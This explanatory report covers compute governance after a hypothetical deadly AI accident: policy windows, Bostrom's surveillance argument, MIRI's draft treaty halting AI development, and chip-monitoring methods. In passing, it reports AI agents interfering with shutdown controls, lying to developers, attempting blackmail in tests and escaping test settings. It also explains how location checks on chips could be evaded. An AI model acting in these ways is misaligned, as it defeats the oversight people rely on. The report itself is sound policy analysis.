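# Surveillance and limits on computing after a deadly AI accident

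## The steps from an accident to a security state

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or limiting access to the advanced chips that AI models need. Governments already do this to a small extent, mainly through export controls that keep the best chips from rival countries. Much stronger versions have been proposed, and many AI policy researchers expect that governments could adopt them if an AI system killed a large number of people and the public demanded action. Some of these researchers see this as a chance to finally bring a dangerous technology under control. Others fear that frightened governments would build a surveillance system that soon covered people as well as machines, and that nobody would later dismantle it.

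### What a training run leaves behind

In AI, "compute" means processing power, counted in arithmetic operations or in numbers of chips. Building a model takes the most compute during the training run, when the model learns from a vast body of text, images or other data. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, and using the model means running new inputs through those numbers. A handful of companies make frontier models, the most capable of their time, and most of those companies keep the weights to themselves. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines.

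*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator would control chips rather than data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply a buyer, and a few firms dominate several key steps in making them. Large training runs are also easy to notice because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a single data centre, which draws a lot of power.

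A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule applies, and lawmakers have often chosen 10^26 operations in training. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and its owner keeps it busy 40% of the time, a run of that size takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Eight such chips would need almost a thousand years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. Faster chips lower these figures, but the run would still need more equipment than fits in a garage.

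Yet eight chips are enough to run many finished open-weight models. A government that looks for large training runs may therefore detect a model being trained but miss what people later do with it. Sastry and colleagues concede that some small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks, and they expect that other kinds of rules will have to address those.

### Warning shots and policy windows

AI researchers use "warning shot" to mean an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger seem real to the public and to officials. It doesn't have to kill anyone. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was arguably a warning shot, because within weeks it showed millions of people what the technology could do. A deadly accident is not a warning shot if people blame it on one bad product or one careless operator and conclude nothing about the future.

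The usual account of when such events change policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who described three streams that run more or less independently. The first is problems, the conditions that officials have come to think they must act on. The second is solutions, which specialists draft and refine, often for years, before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, a policy window opens and large changes can pass. The window soon closes, and nothing changes unless somebody pushes a proposal through in time. ChatGPT opened such a window. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, but the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration.

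In Kingdon's account, policymakers responding to a crisis mostly choose among proposals that already exist. Compute controls are well placed to be chosen because people have worked them out in some detail. Sastry and colleagues describe, among other things, compulsory reports from cloud companies on large training runs, an international register of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and hardware that lets an authority enforce rules remotely. They disagree about which of these, if any, are desirable. A legislature in a hurry might adopt one of them even if the accident had little to do with large training runs.

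### Five steps, each of which can fail

A security state here means a government that cites a threat to justify lasting powers of secret monitoring and prevention, and whose courts and legislatures check those powers only weakly. Inspection powers alone do not make a government a security state. Bank examiners, for example, have standing powers, but the public knows what those powers are and a bank can challenge them in court.

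The feared path from an accident to such a state has five steps.

1. People die, and the public blames an AI system. This fails if nobody can establish what the system did, or if the blame settles on a negligent hospital or a careless officer.
2. The public and officials demand control. Attention may move on first, or a trial and compensation may satisfy people.
3. Control takes the form of monitoring and limiting compute. Governments have other instruments, such as liability for damage, compulsory safety tests, or a ban on one particular use.
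4. Monitoring spreads from machines to people. A register of chips in large data centres holds little about private persons. A know-your-customer check, which obliges companies that rent out computing to establish who their customers are, collects more, and inspection of what those customers run collects far more. The step fails if the law keeps to industrial sites.
5. The powers outlast the emergency. They may instead expire, or a court may strike them down. The claim that government powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back goes by the name of the ratchet effect.

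The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole path has about a 33% chance, and if each has a 50% chance, the path has about a 3% chance. So two people who differ moderately on each step can disagree widely about the whole path. Estimates of the later steps based on quiet times are probably too low, because a public frightened enough to bring about the second step would probably resist less at the fourth and fifth. The product also covers only this route, and a government could acquire the same powers without an accident.

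Advocates of compute controls want the sequence to stop at the third step. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of such controls. They recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and review the controls periodically. These recommendations are safeguards against the fourth and fifth steps, respectively.

### Deaths attributed to AI by December 2026

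No reliable total exists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, had reached entry number 1697 by September 2026, but most of its entries are not lethal. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 entries added between May and July. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27. Another 18 concerned robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies, because they partly reflect what the editors happened to research. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to grade the severity of the same incidents, similarly cautions that the sample is biased because people report incidents voluntarily.

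When the entries involve deaths, the number is usually small. Atherton lists an allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the suicide of the Montreal web developer Alice Carrier after conversations with the same chatbot, and a fatal crash at a Texas home in which a Tesla driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on. Most of the titles of such entries contain "allegedly" or "reportedly", and how much the software contributed remains uncertain.

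Many people died in one event with a reported AI role, a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, up to at least 175 in an article for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and can suggest sites to strike.

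Maven's role in the Minab strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said human analysts either missed the signs that part of a Revolutionary Guard compound had become a school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. By their account, AI might well have caught the mistake. Six months later, Bloomberg published accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed the walls and the playground, but the main military database was never updated. Maven then included the school among its recommended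 targets, according to EconoTimes's summary of the same reporting, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much.

These accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. Both start from an outdated record that people had failed to correct, and in neither did the software order the attack. They differ on whether speed and misplaced trust in Maven made people less likely to catch the error. The inquiry could settle more of this, but the Pentagon had still not published it in late October. The question of whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target dominated public debate, but *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes it as narrow. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the war had largely done what their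 makers programmed them to do, while the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. On present evidence, the Minab attack looks like the result of a human error that AI helped to pass along quickly.

AI may have contributed to many more wartime deaths than those in this one strike. Israel's armed forces used software in Gaza to recommend buildings and people as targets, but they did so over a long campaign, which makes it hard to attribute a specific number of deaths to the software.

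By December 2026, no AI system was publicly known to have killed many people in a single event outside war. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes a Vienna database of incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which had 30 entries since 2022. The kinds of incident it mentions are deleted files, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. A much longer list includes the AI break-ins of 2026, in which models under test got into real organisations' computers. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that most incidents on that list are not known to have caused real-world harm.

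The Minab strike suggests that, in the path's early steps, people can be quick to blame AI when it is already in the news. Albergotti describes people blaming AI immediately, well before anyone had evidence. For comparison, the article in Lawfare cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. The United States called them tragic mistakes or incidents. Minab came days after a public quarrel between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, and people began to speculate that Anthropic's model was partly at fault.

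The third step did not follow in the same way. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary about the use of AI in the strikes, but they questioned the military's conduct rather than who trains models and on how many chips. In the civilian precedents that Albergotti mentions, the consequences also fell on the operator. Uber shut its self-driving programme after a single accident, and a similar incident ended the robotaxi service of its competitor Cruise in San Francisco.

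### Three invented accidents

The argument about compute depends on a case in which an AI system kills hundreds of people with no soldier or driver in between. None of these events quite fits that description, so this section uses three invented cases of this kind. In each, a hospital network fails, doctors lose access to records, test results and drug orders for days, and 300 patients die. The cases differ in who was behind the model and which chips it used.

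In case A, a well-known company is testing its model by having it practise breaking into dummy computers. Somebody has left the test machines connected to the internet, and the model escapes and gets into the hospitals' network instead. The company responsible is easy to identify and locate, it has detailed logs, and the authorities already know where its chips are.

In case B, an unknown person downloads an open-weight model, rents a few chips and directs the model to attack the hospitals. This person needs no large training run, because a developer trained the model long before and published the weights. Investigators may find little more than a rental account in a false name.

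In case C, a secret developer trains a dangerous model on undeclared chips, and the model brings the network down. The training leaves traces because it draws power and fills a building with hardware, but either nobody is looking for them or the developer hides them well. Chip monitoring is meant for such cases, but the rental in case B would probably go unnoticed unless somebody was watching customers.

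### Who wants what

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, enforced by monitoring chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies might be so destructive that only near-total surveillance could contain them. Sastry and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue for narrower oversight focused on industrial-scale computing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may have powerful models, and like many developers of open-weight models, they distrust controls that leave AI in a few hands. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck told Mawson that only serious consequences such as jail time would restrain the companies. President Trump has rejected what he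 calls "overly burdensome regulation" and offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary framework.

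## The case for a worldwide halt under monitoring

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a technology could one day justify watching everyone. The paper is mostly about weapons and mentions AI only in passing. The halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants would need much narrower monitoring, mainly of chips. Bostrom and MIRI both think that some inventions may be too dangerous to allow even once, and both doubt that governments could build the means of control in time if they waited for a disaster.

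### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known a bomb would be so hard to build when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose instead that any science student could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover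 the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass. Out of billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

Bostrom generalises from this to the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, so that many actors pursue their own interest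 and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the damage comes about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | The glass-and-battery bomb | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
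| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, in some cases |

In a note, Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent machines under type 2a, because a developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival. Type 2a problems call for agreement among a few powerful actors. Bostrom doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much with these, and thinks it might even worsen conflict between states. An AI model that let anyone make a deadly plague at home would belong to type 1, where his argument leads to universal surveillance. Case B, the lone attacker with a downloaded model, has the form of a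 type 1 problem, but 300 deaths are far short of devastation unless such attacks become very common.

### The panopticon and its price

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and global governance. He regards the first two as only partial. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing motives would do little against type 1 vulnerabilities, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one would-be destroyer or thousands. Halving their number might therefore cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

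To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in all directions. Software interprets the sound and pictures as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch for abuse by the officers. The officers work in "patriot monitoring stations", and the name suggests that Bostrom did not mean the picture to be attractive.

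The often-quoted cost is also conditional. Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world output. He did not price any existing equipment. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

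Bostrom stops short of recommending all this. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says very little about the reasons on the other side, warns readers not to infer that they are weak, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". The argument supports only the power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority condemns. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories.

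A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom suggests that a government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody might later turn on.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Very few people want to kill millions, and fewer still have the skill, but Bostrom argues that the share need not be large. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" who would want such destruction. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Two groups are weak evidence for that rate, although one person with a sufficiently destructive technology would be enough.

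Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the number of would-be destroyers isn't fixed. He proposes that totalitarian rule turns a significant number of people into would-be destroyers, so heavy surveillance could add to the danger it is supposed to contain. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect is. By Bostrom's reasoning about uncertainty, if halving the number of such people lowers the risk only a little, doubling it should raise the risk only a little.

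Another objection is that the urn makes invention look like chance, when people can steer technology. *Democratising Risk* criticises the study of existential risk as a whole for its apparent technological determinism, the belief that technology advances on its own course whatever people choose. Ćirković suggests mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers could recognise the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that a good mechanic can work out which group of parts in a car is likely to fail without knowing every part.

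Bostrom accepts some of this, and Ćirković calls his own proposals additions to Bostrom's framework rather than criticisms of it. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he suggests that the balls in the urn may have textures that hint at their colour. In his view, slowing a technology delays the danger but doesn't remove it, since somebody else may eventually make the discovery. A detailed map would also show would-be destroyers where to look. Anyone who found a black ball on the map would still have to persuade every country not to draw it.

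The most serious objection is that surveillance on this scale could itself be catastrophic. Bostrom grants that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government guided by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He replies that designers could split control of the system, so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone sees the data. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. He expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

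Neither reply is conclusive. Bostrom himself says the feasibility of split control needs more study, and a careless government may inherit a system that a careful one built. He also doesn't estimate the probability of a black ball or of lasting tyranny, so his argument cannot show which danger is greater. The argument would give a government little reason to watch everybody after an accident that killed hundreds, unless the accident also showed that much larger attacks had become easy.

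### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI's argument concerns one black ball, artificial superintelligence, which is AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

MIRI argues that AI development should stop altogether until somebody solves the alignment problem, that is, how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of weights that training sets automatically, and nobody can read off the resulting goals or set them by hand. Yet models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If a superintelligent system's goals differed from human ones, it might kill people to stop them from building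 a rival, or as a side effect of something else, and humanity would have no second attempt at alignment.

People can support a halt without sharing the certainty in the book's title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. It cites a 2023 survey of people drawn from leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, while most put the chance lower.

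### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues turned MIRI's position into a draft treaty of fifteen articles, whose numbers they describe as best guesses. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join. An Executive Council, at first made up of only these two countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would register chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for up to 30 days.

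Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and move them into such facilities. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Chip factories would also be monitored, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

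The limits on training depend on the number of operations.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

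These limits are strict. The ban begins at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual legal threshold of 10^26, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24, would have broken it. The limits also fit the rule on clusters. By the draft's own figures, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with a small cluster would have to run it for years.

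Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Each country would set up an agency to penalise violations, and foreign officials might interview researchers and keep track of where they work. These measures raise the question of whether a free country could accept such limits on rights, but they are partly meant to protect private computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Without limits on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they write that monitoring those is "certainly not morally desirable". The research ban is meant to keep the problem from turning into Bostrom's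 type 1. The ban may have to take effect quickly, since the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in a December 2025 post that the cost of catching up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year.

The draft concedes that central registers of chips and the tracking of researchers could serve an authoritarian government, but argues that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, with little public oversight. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near. For people who doubt that, it weighs a speculative danger against powers that governments would gain immediately.

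The agreement would have no end date. According to the proposal, the halt could last decades, and the restrictions could be lifted once alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines.

The design's weakest point may be its treatment of the two leading powers. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the Executive Council, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, whistleblowers and what it could infer from the refusal.

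Later versions keep the same design. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement in July under the same title, and by September the team's blog listed no newer draft. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a global moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

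### Force, war and the Baruch Plan

A halt fails if one capable country ignores it. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky therefore wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. He wanted states to make a rule and enforce it against everyone, including countries that had never signed. He was not calling for private violence.

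The draft agreement contains a more cautious version. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must explain its actions publicly, stop once the danger has passed and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. But the definitions widen the grounds for an attack, because anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, even if the run is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3.

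The obvious objection is that such enforcement could start a war. A country outside the agreement has not consented to enforcement and may treat an airstrike as an act of war. Several of the countries best able to build advanced AI have nuclear weapons, and if China or the United States withdrew, enforcement would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for narrow military action. But the United States was at war with Iran eight months later, so the example does little to show that such actions stay narrow.

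MIRI replies that the danger of war exists anyway. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might strike without any treaty, and the agreement would give it inspections, a procedure for disputes and time to use them. MIRI does not favour relying on threats alone, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold AI back through sabotage and deterrence, and judges the risk of catastrophe there unacceptable. MIRI's reply is strongest if all the major governments share its fear. If none does, nobody will sign. The risk of war is greatest when some governments are frightened enough to strike and others see no reason to stop.

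How much risk of war is worth accepting depends heavily on the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose enforcement adds a 5% chance of a war that kills a billion people, an expected loss of 50 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, enforcement would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as it is expected to take. On this arithmetic, somebody who believes that the danger is 10% and that the halt would work should support enforcement, while somebody who puts the danger at 0.1% should oppose it. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for enforcement.

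The closest historical attempt was the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all the dangerous stages of atomic energy, from the mines onwards. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and the plan was never adopted. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, did not impose the plan by force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom notes that most scientists on the American bomb project had favoured proposals of this kind but had little influence by then.

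MIRI's draft avoids the two points on which the Baruch Plan failed, because the United States and China would accept limits together and each would keep a veto. But Baruch wanted to abolish the veto so that a violator could not use it to protect itself, and the draft brings that problem back. AI chips might be easier to bargain over than bombs, since countries could keep using them for permitted work. Still, the 1946 talks failed less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, even though nobody could doubt what the technology did.

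### Why not wait for a warning shot

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise supporters of a halt not to put their hopes in a frightening accident. They think a clear warning may never come. AI models have already lied to their developers, tried to blackmail people in tests and attempted to escape from laboratory settings, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the world has responded with indifference. Each new incident looks like a slightly worse version of an old one.

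They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from any survivable disaster. They argue that a superintelligence trying to kill people would not fail, so a warning shot would have to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI companies could say that bad people were the real danger and that the companies must quickly build better defences. The three invented accidents are open to similar interpretations. In case A the company could promise to isolate its test machines properly, and in case B the government could target open-weight models. Only case C points directly to secret training, and even there people might blame the secrecy rather than the technology.

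*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which MIRI's technical team published in August 2026, argues that visceral harm is not enough to produce an effective response. The event should also be sudden, so that people do not gradually get used to the danger, and unexpected enough to change their minds. It must also happen while prevention is still possible.

That last condition matters most to Scher and colleagues. If governments stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, they can concentrate on controlling training. Once such a model exists, they must also control how people use it, which requires more invasive monitoring. Delay also lets more chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. On this view, people who fear surveillance have a reason to support an early halt. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that nobody has trained a dangerous model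 yet. Scher and colleagues made that judgement about the models of August 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments respond well to shocks. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts warned about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility alone should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, such research continued largely without restriction around the world, and the issue had become more partisan.

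Their other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in government had prepared for it. This agrees with Kingdon's account of policy windows. The precedent is uncomfortable, though, because a government could just as easily use the disaster to pass other unrelated measures, such as new powers over its citizens.

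MIRI's 2026 *Summary* recommends a gradual path that begins with modest preparations. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advised against taking smaller steps first, on the ground that the situation was already out of control. Under the newer plan, the United States and China would start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits that both could verify. MIRI expects political will to appear suddenly if it appears at all, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss, and wants the later stages ready by then.

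## The case for overseeing only the largest computing sites

MIRI's draft would require inspection of every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips. Sastry and colleagues would start with the sites that hold thousands of chips, and they do not call for a halt. A government that knew who was carrying out the largest training runs could impose ordinary duties, such as safety tests, on those few companies. It would not need to monitor anyone who owns a gaming computer or rents a handful of chips.

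The other half of the case is that a method for watching the largest sites should be in place before an accident happens. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments use blunt measures when they cannot check whether others follow a rule. Their example is the American export controls, which keep the best chips from more than a dozen countries and so block harmless buyers as well as armies. With a trusted way to check how buyers used the chips, the United States could sell more of them. Similarly, after a deadly accident, legislators who already had a working method for watching the largest sites would have less excuse to demand every customer's records. But nobody knows whether they would hold back, and they might demand the records anyway.

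### Why chips rather than code

Sastry and colleagues base their case on the properties of AI chips and their supply. Large clusters can be detected, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and production depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore regulate almost every advanced chip at its source.

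The fourth property, quantifiability, matters most for monitoring. A chip has a known top speed, so multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the most computing their owner can have done. A thousand chips that each manage 10^15 operations a second can do at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, whatever the owner says. That rules out a training run of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't show that the owner's model is harmless. Baker and colleagues stress that even if a government could verify perfectly that a model stayed under a limit, it might have chosen the wrong limit.

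Existing laws make little use of this arithmetic. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, but developers report the totals themselves. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking them.

### What each method reveals

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, studied how to combine methods so that one catches what another misses. The methods differ widely in what they expose.

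| Method | What the monitor learns | What stays private | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips, and where | What the chips compute | On paper |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip computes | In use on some chips |
| Know-your-customer check | Who rents chips, and for what stated purpose | The customer's data and code | Partly in use |
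| Billing and usage data | How much computing a customer used, and probably what kind | Data, code and weights | Cloud companies already collect it |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Software, if inspectors may not open it | No international inspectorate exists |
| Power meters and satellites | That a large site exists and is busy | Nearly everything else | Usable for rough detection |
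| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Only what the law protects | Could start quickly |
| Network taps, sensors and counters on chips | Whether the declared work is the work that ran | Data, code and weights, if the design succeeds | Mostly research |

### Counting and locating chips

A chip register would work much like a register of cars. The factory gives each chip a number, the maker reports the first sale, and every later owner reports transferring, moving or scrapping it. An inspector can then compare the register with the chips in the data centre. Sastry and colleagues include an international register among their options, but even the United States has known little about where its exported chips end up. In 2025, TechSpot reported that the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls had no information on where Nvidia's high-end chips were.

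A server with a good clock can check where a chip is. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light is about a third slower in glass fibre and every router adds a delay.

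An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and cannot pass for a chip in Singapore. Using several servers narrows the possible area, since the chip must be close enough to each one to reply in the time measured. The check fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and puts it into another machine at the permitted address.

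The engineer Tim Fist told reporters that the method would identify the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

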